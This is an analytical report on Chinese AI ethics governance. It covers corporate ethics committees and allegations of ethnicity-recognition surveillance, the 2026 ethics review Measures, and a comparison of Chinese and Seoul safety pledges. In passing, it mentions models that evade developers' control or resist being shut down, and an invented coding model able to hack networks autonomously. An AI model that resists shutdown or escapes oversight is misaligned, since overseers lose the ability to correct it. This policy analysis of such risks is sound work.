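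If Alibaba's account is right, press reports led the company to change a product on ethical grounds almost two years before it announced the committee. The account also shows why an early review would be useful, since engineers had built and tested a feature that the company later found unacceptable, and nobody had stopped them.

### The allegations against Megvii and SenseTime

MERICS named Megvii, SenseTime and the face-recognition firms Yitu and CloudWalk among the companies associated with software for tracking minorities. It reported that several video-surveillance projects across China had required the ability to detect Uyghurs. In Xinjiang, where at least a million Muslims were in detention camps, AI played a large part in surveillance, although people still decided whom to treat as a terrorist.

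Software built to identify Uyghurs does more harm the more accurate it becomes, whereas ordinary algorithmic bias is usually a fault that a company can often reduce with better data. An ethics team that only checked whether a product worked equally well for all groups could therefore approve such software.

In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put Megvii, SenseTime and other Chinese organisations on the Entity List, saying they were implicated in human rights abuses against Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. In December 2021 the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in SenseTime, alleging that it had developed software that could determine a person's ethnicity, with a particular focus on Uyghurs. SenseTime postponed its Hong Kong share listing and completed it on 30 December.

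Both companies rejected the allegations. Megvii said in 2019 that about 1% of its 2018 revenue came from Xinjiang, and none of its revenue in the first half of 2019. After a 2020 report that Megvii had tested a "Uyghur alarm" with Huawei, the company said it did not design its systems to target or label ethnic groups. SenseTime called the Treasury's accusations unfounded.

Megvii's replies do not fully answer the allegations. Xinjiang's small share of revenue shows that it was a minor market, but a company can still develop a harmful feature for such a market or sell it elsewhere in China. A system may also be able to label ethnic groups at a customer's request even if nobody designed it to do so. An ethics committee with access to the code and contracts could have settled these points, and a published finding would have been far more convincing than a spokesperson's statement.

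SenseTime's committee seems to have published no such finding. Neither its 2022 report nor its 2025 brochure mentions Xinjiang, Uyghurs or the American sanctions, although the brochure includes a year-by-year history of the company's ethics work. SenseTime says its internal library of AI ethics cases contains more than a hundred examples from around the world, but doesn't say whether its own products are among them.

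Ethnicity recognition should clearly be graded E4, the grade for products that go against SenseTime's principles, which include the unbiased use of technology and the protection of human rights. Face recognition for the police is harder to grade. It directly affects individual rights and public safety, so it would normally be E3, which SenseTime allows after a strict review. The decision would then depend on how the police intended to use it, which a supplier may have little chance to find out.

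### Do state demand and profit limit the committees?

MERICS expected little from company ethics bodies in China because safeguards are costly and the government is a major customer. The government also supports AI companies through its policies, so they have financial and political reasons to build what the security services want, and little ability to refuse. MERICS added that many companies did not seem to find this work troubling.

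SenseTime has itself confirmed part of the commercial argument. In its 2022 report, it warned that business teams may neglect ethics work when they see no short-term benefit from it, and wrote that ethics teams have trouble separating their responsibilities from those of existing departments such as information security. It was describing companies in general, but it had been running its own committee for more than two years and presumably had first-hand experience of these problems.

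The commercial argument has since become weaker in SenseTime's case, because the company did much more than it needed to do for a good reputation. It introduced its five grades in 2022, the year after the MERICS survey, and later paid for an audit and went through the certification.

The political argument is harder to answer because SenseTime still depends heavily on visual AI, where it says it has led the Chinese market for nine years in a row, and supplies its city platform to Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Its accounts of the committee's work include no case in which the company refused or restricted a product for a public-security customer. It would need at least one such case to show that the committee can resist state demand.

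Defenders of the committees can reply that the committees change products before the public hears of them. This is plausible because, as MERICS itself acknowledged, a company has good reasons to catch problems early, since regulators and consumers may punish it later. After the face-swapping app ZAO caused an outcry over privacy in 2019, regulators demanded corrections from its parent company and WeChat restricted some access to the app.

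But outside pressure seems to explain most of the known product changes. Alibaba removed its ethnic labels after press reports, and WeChat acted after a public outcry. A named product that one of these committees changed before anyone complained would support the defenders, but SenseTime's 2022 report and 2025 brochure contain no such example.

Perhaps both sides are right about different products. MERICS pointed out that China's data protection rules restrict companies much more than the state. A committee could therefore be quite effective against a product that collects too much consumer data, because the law and the company's commercial interest both support the committee, but nearly powerless over a police contract. SenseTime's chess robot and its city cameras may go through the same five grades but have very different chances of being stopped.

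### The cases that companies do not publish

Companies choose which cases to publish. The history in SenseTime's 2025 brochure has twenty entries, which the company describes as a partial selection with some milestone significance. They include a medical imaging platform, staff training, industry alliances, the certification and a cooperation agreement with Indonesia. None is a product that the committee delayed, changed or rejected.

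The committees may have rejected projects without the cases being published. A company has little reason to announce that its engineers proposed something unethical, and a rejected product may contain trade secrets. Even a complete lack of rejections would not show whether a committee was effective or passive, because engineers who expect a refusal may never make the proposal.

A published rejection would not be conclusive either. The company might have picked a product that was going to fail commercially anyway, or a minor one it lost nothing by dropping. Even an honest account of one difficult case would not show how the ethics team treats other products.

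Totals would be more useful than accounts of individual cases. If SenseTime published how many products it placed in each grade, sent back and dropped, outsiders could see whether the procedure has any effect. They could also ask how many of the E3 products had government customers. An auditor who picked cases at random could check whether the grades were reasonable without the company having to reveal its designs.

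SenseTime may be moving in this direction. Its goals for 2026 and 2027 include publishing reports on AI ethics review and management, to make the work more transparent and share "practical experience and challenges". The company already runs its reviews through tickets on a single platform, so it should be able to count them easily.

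## The legal rules on ethics review and how a review runs

Megvii, SenseTime and Alibaba set up ethics committees voluntarily, but AI companies in China now have much less choice under the law. The authorities have specified who sits on a committee, what it must ask and how quickly it must answer, and they have linked ethics review to the *anquan* rules for AI products.

### From the 2022 opinions to the 2026 Measures

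In March 2022 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics. The opinions set a direction for every field of research but gave companies little to apply. In *企业或需自设伦理委员会*, Gu, You and colleagues (2023), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, found the official ethics texts since 2019 too general to act on.

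MOST and nine other bodies then published the 2023 Measures (*科技伦理审查办法（试行）*) on 8 October 2023, the month Baidu set up its committee. The Measures took effect on 1 December and set a single review procedure for animal experiments, medical research and algorithms.

The 2026 Measures, *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）*, adapt that procedure to AI. Ten departments issued them in a notice dated 20 March 2026, which MIIT published on 2 April. They took effect on the day of issue. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, also at Han Kun) gives that day as 2 April. This date is fairer to companies that could not have read the text earlier. The 2023 Measures apply to anything the 2026 Measures do not cover, so a company has to read both.

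The CAC, which runs the filing system, signed the 2026 Measures, according to the list in GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments*, so it now shares responsibility for the AI ethics rules. It had not signed the 2023 Measures, whose issuing bodies included several research academies and the science commission of the Central Military Commission.

### Which companies need a committee

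The August 2025 draft required only organisations "with the necessary prerequisites" to set up an AI ethics committee. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) notes that the departments dropped this condition from the final text. Concordia AI and Geopolitechs both concluded that companies working on AI must now have a committee.

The final wording is narrower. Article 9 requires a company to set up a committee in line with Article 4 of the 2023 Measures. Under Article 4, an organisation working in the life sciences, medicine or AI needs a committee only if its research touches on "ethically sensitive fields" (科技伦理敏感领域). Other organisations that need ethics reviews may decide for themselves whether to set one up.

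Neither text defines an ethically sensitive field, but some cases are fairly easy:

- **A developer of a large public chatbot** almost certainly needs a committee, because models that can sway public opinion are on the official high-risk list. This applies to Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance, and to start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax.
- **A face-recognition company** very probably needs one too, given what its products can do to people's dignity and privacy.
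- **A company that predicts when factory pumps will fail** probably needs neither a committee nor a review.
- **A company with an occasional project that carries some ethical risk** must have the project reviewed but can send it to a service centre.

Article 12 specifies where project leaders apply if their organisation has no committee. This provision would have little purpose if every organisation had to have one, which counts against reading Article 9 as obliging every AI company to have a committee and Article 4 as governing only the details.

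A committee needs at least seven members, including experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. It must include both men and women and some members from outside the company. SenseTime's 2022 committee had six members, one fewer than the rules now require. The company must also provide staff, an office and a budget, and protect the committee's independence. The rules do not specify whether the committee answers to the board, the chief executive or a department head.

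### From application to decision

The project leader applies to the company's committee or to the service centre the company has commissioned. The application contains a project plan, a risk assessment and a signed promise to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity. The plan covers the project's purpose, staff and funding, how the algorithm works, where the data come from, how the team will test the system, and the expected products and users. The risk assessment comes with plans for monitoring, prevention and emergencies.

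If documents are missing from an application, the committee must tell the applicant about all of them at the same time. When it accepts the application, it chooses the general, simplified or emergency procedure.

The general procedure requires a meeting of at least five members who represent the different kinds of expertise. Outside advisers can give opinions but cannot vote. The 2026 Measures do not specify the majority needed for approval, so the two-thirds rule in the 2023 Measures applies, and a project needs four votes at a meeting of five. It is less clear whether any of the five must come from outside the company, because the attendance rule refers to a list of professional backgrounds.

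Article 15 gives the reviewers six criteria:

| Criterion | What reviewers ask |
|---|---|
| Human well-being | Does the project have scientific and social value? Are its risks reasonable given its benefits? |
| Fairness | Did the team choose its training data sensibly? Has it taken steps against bias, discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation"? |
| Controllability and trustworthiness | Does the system cope with extreme situations and interference? Can users steer it and step in? Are there plans for monitoring and emergencies? |
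| Transparency | Does the team disclose the system's purpose, logic and potential risks? Does it use technical means to make the system easier to explain? |
| Accountability | Do logs record what happened to the data, algorithms and models at each stage? Are the staff qualified? |
| Privacy | Does the team protect private data well enough when it collects, stores and uses them? |

"Algorithmic exploitation" refers mainly to platforms using software to put heavy pressure on their workers. Geopolitechs gives ride-hailing and food delivery as examples. The draft that CSET translated had no separate criterion for privacy, and its last criterion covered human well-being as well as staff qualifications.

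None of the six criteria has a threshold or a prescribed test. Reviewers have to judge what is "reasonable" or "sufficient", so two competent committees could easily reach different decisions on the same project.

The committee has 30 days from acceptance to decide, or longer in complex cases. It can approve the project, refuse it, or ask for changes and review it again. The Chinese phrase for the last option (修改后再审) means "review again after modification", though Geopolitechs' English version translates it as "approval after modification". The 2023 Measures allow both outcomes, but the AI rules list only another review. This makes it harder for a team to start work by promising to make changes later, although the Chinese sentence ends with "etc.", which gives committees some room to decide otherwise.

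An applicant who disagrees with the decision has three working days to appeal. The appeal goes to the same committee, which must decide again within seven working days if the grounds are good enough. People affected by a product cannot appeal against its approval, but anyone may report a violation to the company or the authorities.

### Follow-up, shortcuts and penalties

After approval, the project leader must report any change in the ethical risks. The committee carries out follow-up reviews, normally no more than 12 months apart, and can suspend or end the project.

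Two members can handle a case under the simplified procedure. It is available for projects whose risks are no greater than those of daily life, small changes to approved projects, and follow-up reviews where little has changed. If either member objects or has doubts, or the two disagree, the case moves to the general procedure. Since the committee decides how risky a project is before reviewing it, a lenient committee could use the simplified procedure for a large share of its cases.

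The emergency procedure is for events such as an epidemic or a natural disaster, when someone may need a new AI system quickly. A competitor's product launch would be very unlikely to qualify. Under the procedure, the committee normally decides within 72 hours. The 2023 Measures forbid anyone to use an emergency as a reason to avoid review or lower its standards.

A company must register its committee, including its members, charter and working rules, on a national platform within 30 days of setting it up. It must also submit a report on the committee's work in the previous year by 31 March each year. MOST shares the registered information with other departments. The 2023 Measures call for openness about review systems and procedures, but neither text obliges a company to publish its decisions. Officials may therefore hold some information that SenseTime's public reports leave out, depending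 on how much detail they ask for.

The penalties are vague. The 2023 Measures list the offences, which include starting a project without approval, going beyond what the committee approved and obtaining approval by fraud. The 2026 Measures refer to the laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information, and scientific and technological progress for punishment. A regulator that wanted to fine a company only for skipping a review would have to find a suitable penalty in one of those laws. The company must investigate first. If the company or its head is the suspect, the authority above the company investigates instead. If there is no such authority, the provincial science and technology department does.

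### Expert re-examination

Some projects need a second review by experts whom the government chooses. The official list has three kinds of activity:

- developing systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- developing models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes
- developing highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with *anquan* or health risks

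The three already appeared at the end of the 2023 list, after four kinds of biological and medical research, including work on human embryos.

The company's committee makes the initial judgement on whether a project is on the list. If the project is listed and the committee has approved it, a private company applies to the province, while a centrally owned state enterprise applies to the ministry responsible. A panel of at least five experts then has 30 days to reply, and two-thirds of the panel must agree on the answer. Members of the company's committee may not sit on the panel.

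The panel examines whether the committee's opinion complied with the rules and was reasonable, and nobody has to test the system again. Under the 2023 Measures, a reasonable opinion also takes account of the needs of technological development, so the experts consider those needs as well as the risks. The committee then bases its final decision on the panel's answer. Follow-up reviews of listed projects are normally no more than six months apart, and a major change in the risks requires a new review and a new re-examination.

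### Article 26 and the filing system

Article 26 exempts some listed projects from expert review. The exemption applies if the AI work is already subject to registration, filing or licensing under the rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis (AI-generated or altered media) or generative AI, and if ethics compliance is a condition of approval or part of what the regulator supervises. The company's own committee must still review the project.

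In *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展*, MIIT's science and technology department (2026) presented the waiver as a way to reduce the burden on companies. The 2023 Measures had a similar provision, but it mentioned only "administrative approval and other regulatory measures". It also included a reminder that regulators and companies using the provision should take their ethics duties seriously. The 2026 Measures explicitly mention filing and omit the reminder.

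It is unclear how often the ethics condition is met. The rules on recommendation algorithms and on deep synthesis both require providers to have an ethics review system, which arguably makes ethics part of what the CAC supervises. Geopolitechs describes proof of ethics review as a compulsory part of algorithm filing, but the 2026 Measures contain no such requirement. Duan and colleagues more cautiously give the example of a provider of AI companions that has completed its safety assessment and filing, which can skip the re-examination if the filing already included ethics as a condition.

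The waiver could exempt most chatbots from expert re-examination. The list covers models that can mobilise public opinion, and the CAC uses nearly the same words to decide who must file. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026) explains that providers of recommendation algorithms "with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities" must file them and carry out a safety assessment. A model listed for its influence on opinion will therefore usually need a filing too.

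Article 26 also gives a company a practical reason to run ethics review and filing together, since the same documents could serve both. A single compliance function would then cover ethics and *anquan*, though *anquan* here mostly means content control. No comparable article links ethics review to tests for severe risks.

### An invented example: a chatbot that can sway opinion

Suppose a private company wants to develop a chatbot that discusses the news with millions of users. Its committee accepts the application on 1 June 2026 and takes the full 30 days. The table shows what happens next, with and without the waiver.

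| Step | With re-examination | With the waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Committee passes the project | 1 July 2026 | 1 July 2026 |
| Province receives the application | 6 July | Not needed |
| Experts reply, at the latest | 5 August | Not needed |
| Committee's final decision | 7 August | 1 July |
| Registration of the project, at the latest | 6 September | 31 July |
| First follow-up review, normally by | 7 February 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
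| Annual report, at the latest | 31 March 2027 | 31 March 2027 |

The waiver saves a little over five weeks. The project stays on the list, so the company still has to register it and review it every six months.

However, the list covers the development of a model, while a company files a chatbot shortly before offering it to the public. On 1 July 2026 the company has nothing to file yet. If the waiver requires a completed filing, as in the example by Duan and colleagues, it comes too late for the start of development. If it is enough that the CAC will require a filing later, the company can begin work relying on a check that nobody has made yet. Article 26 can be read either way, and the second reading is more convenient for companies.

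The committee would probably address the main dangers of such a product by asking about biased training data, privacy, warnings to users and what happens when the chatbot goes wrong. Officials had these kinds of risk in mind. MIIT's explanation mentions algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes, and Xinhua's report on the pilot programme adds emotional dependence.

### An invented example: a model with strong cyberattack skills

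Another company trains a model to write software. Its committee accepts the application on 7 September 2026 and approves the project on 28 September as a coding assistant for professional programmers. On 16 November the company's testers find that the model can find unknown flaws in widely used software and break into a corporate network with hardly any human help.

The project is probably within the scope of ethics review, since an attack on a hospital or a power grid would endanger lives and public order. But the committee may never have discussed such an attack, because the risk assessment has to cover the technology's "expected application", and the company expects its customers to use it to repair software. The draft also required applicants to assess the risks of "misuse, and abuse" (CSET's translation). The final text omits those words, and MIIT's explanation does not mention the change.

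The six criteria help only a little in assessing the risk of cyberattacks. A model that attacks any target its user chooses would meet the controllability criterion, because reviewers ask whether users can steer the system. The well-being criterion is more useful, because a committee could decide that the danger outweighs the benefits. But no rule requires the committee to have the model's hacking ability tested or to include a member who understands cyberattacks.

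The high-risk list probably does not cover the coding assistant either. It is not a human–machine system and does not shape public opinion. It may be highly autonomous, but the list refers to systems *for* settings with *anquan* or health risks, and the company is developing this one for ordinary programming. On the wording alone, a committee can consider the model's attack skills but does not have to, and the experts would probably never see the project. This is an interpretation of the text, and the ministries could read it differently.

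There are good arguments for a broader interpretation. "Controllability" has a wider meaning in Chinese policy than in Article 15. In the 2021 ethical norms, it includes people's right to stop an AI system at any time. In *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* (2025), the China Center for Information Industry Development, a state research institute, listed loss of control as one of the five ethical risks of AI and put misuse and abuse of technology under another. A reviewer could reasonably conclude from these texts that a model that escapes control and one that helps criminals are both ethics cases.

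The item on autonomous systems could also cover more than its usual English translation suggests. Geopolitechs translates *anquan* in it as "safety", but the word can also mean "security". If it does here, computer networks are an obvious example of the settings the item describes, and an AI agent that picks its own targets and attacks them would fit the description well.

This argument is convincing for a product sold as an automatic hacking tool, for instance to banks that want to test their own defences. It is much weaker for the coding assistant, even if both products use the same model. The result would be odd, since a criminal could use either product, and it arises because the list depends so much on what a developer intends to sell. The ministries could solve the problem by adding dangerous capabilities to the list, which they can change as needed.

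A general-purpose chatbot with the same hacking abilities could go untested for a different reason. It would be on the list because it can influence public opinion, but the company could try to use its CAC filing to avoid the expert review. The filing deals mainly with content, so neither procedure would clearly require anyone to test the model's ability to attack computer networks.

The ethics committee also has to learn of the discovery of 16 November. The project leader must promptly report a change in the ethical risks, and the committee could then suspend the project. But a leader who sees hacking as a matter for the security team may not consider it an ethical risk. The committee might then hear of it only at the next follow-up review, which could be as late as 28 September 2027. In a company where one department handles both security and ethics, the testers' report would go to the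 people who can stop the project.

### The pilot, the standards and the service centres

On 9 May 2026, MIIT announced a pilot of the new procedure. It ran for six months from 1 June in provinces that host national pilot zones for AI. MLex's *China to start pilot AI-ethics review across key industries in June* (2026) described the pilot as requiring companies and research institutions to conduct ethics reviews. Each province was to nominate one or two cities and submit its plans by 20 May.

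SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* lists the programme's targets. Provinces had to carry out at least three expert reviews of high-risk projects, and MIIT was to use the results to help update the high-risk list. The programme was also to produce more than five standards and a database of ethics cases. Organisations without a committee could turn to local review centres.

Three expert reviews in six months is a low target for a province with many AI companies, but it may be sensible for a trial because the officials were also learning the work. MIIT's promise of public recognition, favourable policies and funding for successful regions is more concerning, because it gives a city a reason to complete many reviews but little reason to refuse a local company's project.

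Standards will have to supply most of the detail that the 2026 Measures lack. Concordia AI reports that CAICT and the China Electronics Standardization Institute plan standards on risk assessment, committees, service centres, review procedures and reviewers' skills. A standard on risk assessment could easily restore coverage of misuse to the application papers, or require a cyberattack test for the most capable models. If it covers only bias, privacy and content, most committees will probably review only those topics.

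CAICT also said it would explore setting up its own service centre. This would be useful to start-ups, which may find it hard to recruit seven suitable people. It would also give CAICT a further role, alongside those it has in the safety pledges and in model testing. The 2026 Measures forbid a service centre from carrying out both the first review and the expert re-examination of the same project, but they do not stop it from reviewing a project under standards its parent body wrote, or one from a company whose models that body also tests.

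### Evidence of compliance by late 2026

There is little public evidence so far of how companies are following the 2026 Measures. On 26 August MIIT told a press conference that it was organising AI ethics reviews and services in several cities (Jiang Huizi, 2026, *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查*). This confirms that the pilot was under way, but it does not show how many companies had registered a committee or how many projects the reviewers had sent back. The pilot did not end until 30 November, and the cities still had to write their final reports. SenseTime's certificate of January 2025 shows only that one well-prepared company met a standard that predates the Measures.

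The institutions around the companies are also new. The 2022 opinions called for a national society for science and technology ethics. Its founders launched it at Fudan University in Shanghai on 27 November 2026, as Wen and Fan (2026) reported in *推动科技向上向善 中国科技伦理学会成立*. Its charter tasks it with research and ethical norms but gives it no power over companies.

According to Liu (2026), *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理*, Jiang Xiaojuan, a governance scholar at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued at the society's first conference that science and technology ethics had plenty of agreement but too little action. She also said its principles were hard to put into practice because nobody had worked out how to measure them. The six criteria in Article 15 have the same problem.

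## The texts of the safety pledges compared

The ethics rules do not clearly require anyone to test a model for severe risks, so a company that runs such tests probably runs them under its own policy or a safety pledge. Chinese companies signed the Seoul Commitments in 2024 and early 2025, the 2024 AIIA Commitments in December 2024, and a pledge on AI agents in February 2026. The revised AIIA text, the 2025 Commitments Framework, did not come with a list of company signatories.

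### Who signed what

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) named 16 organisations on 21 May 2024, and Zhipu was the only Chinese one. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers approached several Chinese companies before the summit because the pledge would be of limited use without them.

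MiniMax and 01.AI had joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments by February 2025. The UK government's official web page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records new signatories on 7 February, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) counts three Chinese companies among the signatories. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on how the industry manages AI safety, gives a total of 20 signatories by September 2025.

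The AIIA pledge attracted far more Chinese companies. Seventeen signed it on 24 December 2024. The English copy in AGORA translates some registered names so literally that they are hard to recognise. "DeepQuest" is DeepSeek, "Zero One Everything" is 01.AI and "Shanghai Xiyu" is MiniMax. Under their usual names, the signatories were:

- the internet and technology groups Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, and ByteDance through its cloud business, Volcano Engine
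- the start-ups 01.AI, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu
- the older AI companies 4Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii and SenseTime
- the cybersecurity company 360
- the state-owned China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary

Moonshot was not among them, though five more companies had signed by January 2026, according to CAICT. ByteDance's Volcano Engine promised to set up safety teams "within the enterprise", which may or may not include the Seed research team.

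Megvii and SenseTime, both known for their ethics committees, could sign the AIIA pledge because it covers AI of every kind. The Seoul Commitments apply only to "frontier AI", defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so few of them would have applied to a company that mainly sells face recognition. Of the 17 AIIA signatories, only Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI also signed the Seoul Commitments, either at the summit or soon afterwards.

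It is harder to tell whom the 2025 Commitments Framework binds. Yu Xiaohui, president of CAICT and secretary-general of the AIIA, led its release in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 with representatives of Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and a state research institute. In the bilingual text, CAICT's *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), "members of" CnAISDA make the commitments. Concordia AI lists CnAISDA's founding members as universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks, with no companies among them.

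CAICT said it would put the framework into practice with "the signatory companies", presumably those that had signed the AIIA pledge. But accepting six commitments in 2024 did not mean accepting a seventh or a rewritten sixth.

### The clauses side by side

| Subject | Seoul Commitments | 2024 AIIA Commitments | 2025 Commitments Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible team | Roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources | A designated leader and specialised teams | As in 2024 |
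| Testing before release | Risk assessment; red-teaming for "severe and novel threats" | Red-teaming before a release or update; reliability in fields such as healthcare and finance | As in 2024 |
| Data security | No clause on training data or users' data | Action against data poisoning; encryption and access controls | As in 2024 |
| Infrastructure | Protection of unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders | Monitoring, penetration tests and incident response | As in 2024 |
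| Transparency | Capabilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses; progress on the pledge | Capabilities, limitations, fields of use and risks; safety measures | As in 2024 |
| Severe-risk thresholds | Yes, with reasons and examples | None; "realistic safety risk baselines" | None; the same baselines |
| Promise not to develop or deploy above them | Yes | None | None |
| Published safety framework | Yes, by the Paris summit of February 2025 | None | None |
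| Open-source models | No clause | "Appropriate safety measures" | As in 2024 |
| Misuse | Part of every risk assessment | Not mentioned | Assessment and prevention in high-risk settings |

Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its faults. A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

The Chinese texts are stricter than the Seoul commitments in several places. Chinese signatories have to designate a leader for AI *anquan*, whereas Seoul signatories only have to assign "roles". The Chinese clauses on data are much more detailed and cover common failures, such as a chatbot revealing one customer's files to another. Singer likewise found the Chinese pledge more comprehensive on data and infrastructure.

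Both pledges include a promise to test models, but the tests have different aims. Under Commitment II, companies give priority to testing a large model's understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and its performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A tester working from that list would probably catch a model that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine, but could easily miss one that gives accurate advice on making a nerve agent, because nothing in the clause concerns dangerous knowledge. Seoul signatories promise to look for "severe and novel threats", both internally and with outside testers.

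None of the Seoul, 2024 and 2025 texts contains the word "ethics", whereas the AIIA's 2019 draft pledge included ethical reviews. The later texts also have no rule about where in a company the safety team belongs, so a company can combine safety and ethics compliance or keep them separate. SenseTime, for example, could assign safety to the people who run its ethics reviews or to a separate laboratory, and would keep Commitment I either way.

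### Baselines and thresholds

The nearest Chinese equivalent to a threshold is in Commitment I, under which companies "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines". The Chinese wording (符合实际需求的安全风险基线) is closer to "baselines that meet actual needs", and each company determines its own needs.

In information security, a baseline is usually a minimum standard of protection, such as a list of settings that every server must have. A Seoul threshold is a maximum, the point at which the danger from a model becomes intolerable. A company can meet a baseline by completing a checklist, without knowing how dangerous its model is.

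CAICT uses "baseline" in both senses. Its 2026 report advises developers to set a "safety baseline" at the design stage, meaning a uniform security architecture and standards for what may enter the system. The same report uses "baseline requirements" for the rules in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that tie a model's release to its level of risk. A signatory could therefore read Commitment I as a promise to set thresholds, but one unwilling to do so could read it as a promise to maintain system security, and the text would not contradict that reading.

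The Seoul commitments allow less of this. Signatories must define thresholds in a way that makes it possible to assess whether a model has crossed them. They must also explain how they chose the thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations and monitor how close a model is to a threshold. If they cannot bring the risk below the threshold, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

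That promise also has a weakness, since each company sets its own thresholds. A company should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate, but it could still set a threshold so high that no model ever reaches it. It may also change its approach if it publishes the reasons. The safeguard is that the thresholds and any changes appear in a public document, so outsiders can object if a threshold is unreasonably high.

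The invented coding assistant from the ethics rules shows the practical difference. Suppose its testers had discovered its hacking skills before the release:

- **If the company had signed at Seoul**, it would need a threshold for severe risks, and cyberattacks are an obvious candidate. It would have to compare the model with that threshold, add safeguards and test whether they work. If they did not bring the risk down far enough, a release would break the pledge.
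- **If it had signed only the AIIA pledge**, it would need a safety team, a red-team test, a process for dealing with the risk and a notice to the public about potential risks, which could go into the service agreement. It might well hold the model back, but it could release it without clearly breaking any of the six commitments.

The gap matters most for open-source models, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are especially strong. A company can switch off a dangerous model on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. "Appropriate safety measures" for open-source releases could mean a very careful test before release or a paragraph in the licence. The Seoul commitments have no separate clause on open-source models, although the promise not to deploy would apply to them.

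### Other Seoul promises without a Chinese counterpart

Thresholds, the promise to stop and the published framework are the largest omissions. The 2024 AIIA text also has no equivalent of several smaller Seoul promises:

- to have outsiders red-team the models
- to give outsiders an incentive to find and report vulnerabilities
- to protect unreleased weights against theft by employees
- to help users recognise AI-generated sound and pictures
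- to tell the public when the company changes its approach, and why
- to explain what part governments, academics and the public play in assessing the risks

Some of these omissions probably make little difference. Chinese companies have to label AI-generated content anyway, and CAICT treats labelling and filing as ordinary legal compliance in its report. Filing also gives the government information that a Seoul signatory would share only voluntarily. The 2025 text partly fills another gap, because Commitment VII includes sharing risk-assessment experience with other countries.

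The lack of outside testers is more serious. Commitment II allows all testing to be done by the company's own employees, whose employer wants to release the model. The signatories accept "the oversight of all stakeholders" but do not promise them access to models or test results.

### What changed in Commitment VI

Of the six commitments, only the wording of Commitment VI, on "frontier safety and security research", changed much between 2024 and 2025.

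In 2024 the companies promised to assess security risks in new applications, such as agents based on large models and "embodied intelligence" (mostly robots). The pledge puts these risks, including "potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements", in one sentence under the term *anquan*. Bias and discrimination are standard subjects of ethics review, where they fall under the fairness criterion. "Uncontrollable elements" could mean anything from a robot that does not respond to its stop button to a model that evades its developers' control.

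The 2025 text replaces the sentence with a promise by CnAISDA members to strengthen the assessment of misuse "in frontier fields" and to prevent potential misuse "in high-risk scenarios". The Chinese word for "high-risk", 高危, suggests serious danger. Neither version mentions weapons, pathogens or cyberattacks, but releasing the coding assistant would at least be hard to reconcile with the 2025 version.

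In the Seoul text, "frontier" describes the model, which must be among the most capable in the world, while in Commitment VI it describes the field of use. A fairly weak model in a new kind of robot would therefore be a frontier case under the 2024 Chinese wording but not under the Seoul text. A very strong model used for ordinary programming might be one only under the Seoul text.

The 2024 sentence is good evidence that its drafters saw ethics and safety risks as a single list, because they put bias next to loss of control when they could have left it to the ethics authorities. Seventeen companies signed the pledge, so they were at least willing to accept such a list.

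The 2025 change could be read as a deliberate split of the list between the pledge and the ethics rules, and the dates fit this reading fairly well. MIIT and other departments published their draft ethics rules twelve days after the framework came out. By April 2026, bias appeared only in the ethics rules, which no longer explicitly mentioned misuse, a risk the revised pledge did cover.

But the pattern may be an accident. CAICT described the framework as adding international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks, and gave no reason for removing anything. If the drafters had wanted to focus the list on frontier risks, they would probably have kept "uncontrollable elements", since loss of control is one of the main frontier risks, but they removed it along with bias. They may have just wanted a shorter sentence.

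CAICT, which led the 2025 text, also mixed ethics and safety in its own work six months later, whether or not it had meant to separate them there. Its January 2026 report includes algorithmic bias, emotional dependence and models that resist being shut down under AI *anquan*. The report describes the AIIA's safety benchmark as testing models for content safety, data security and science and technology ethics. It recommends a single specialist team to cover algorithms, data and ethics.

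Neither version can show how any company manages its risks. A company may have signed the 2024 text even though its ethics committee and model testers had never met, while another may use a single list that is much better than either version of Commitment VI. Because the 2025 text has no company signatures, its new wording is mainly evidence about CAICT and its partners in CnAISDA and provides little evidence about the companies.

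### The pledges on AI agents

The drafters removed agents from Commitment VI in 2025, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that 13 Chinese companies signed separate AI agent safety commitments, led by the AIIA, in early February 2026. It does not name the companies or quote the text. The AIIA held its plenary meeting on 3 February, but SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026) mentions only a joint initiative on green AI and six research products, including a new version of the safety benchmark.

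Too little is known about this pledge to count it for or against anyone. It may contain thresholds for stopping an agent, or it may repeat the 2024 text with "agent" in place of "model". Its timing is more informative, because the AIIA was working on the subject before OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread quickly in China, led several government agencies to warn about data leaks and malicious plug-ins.

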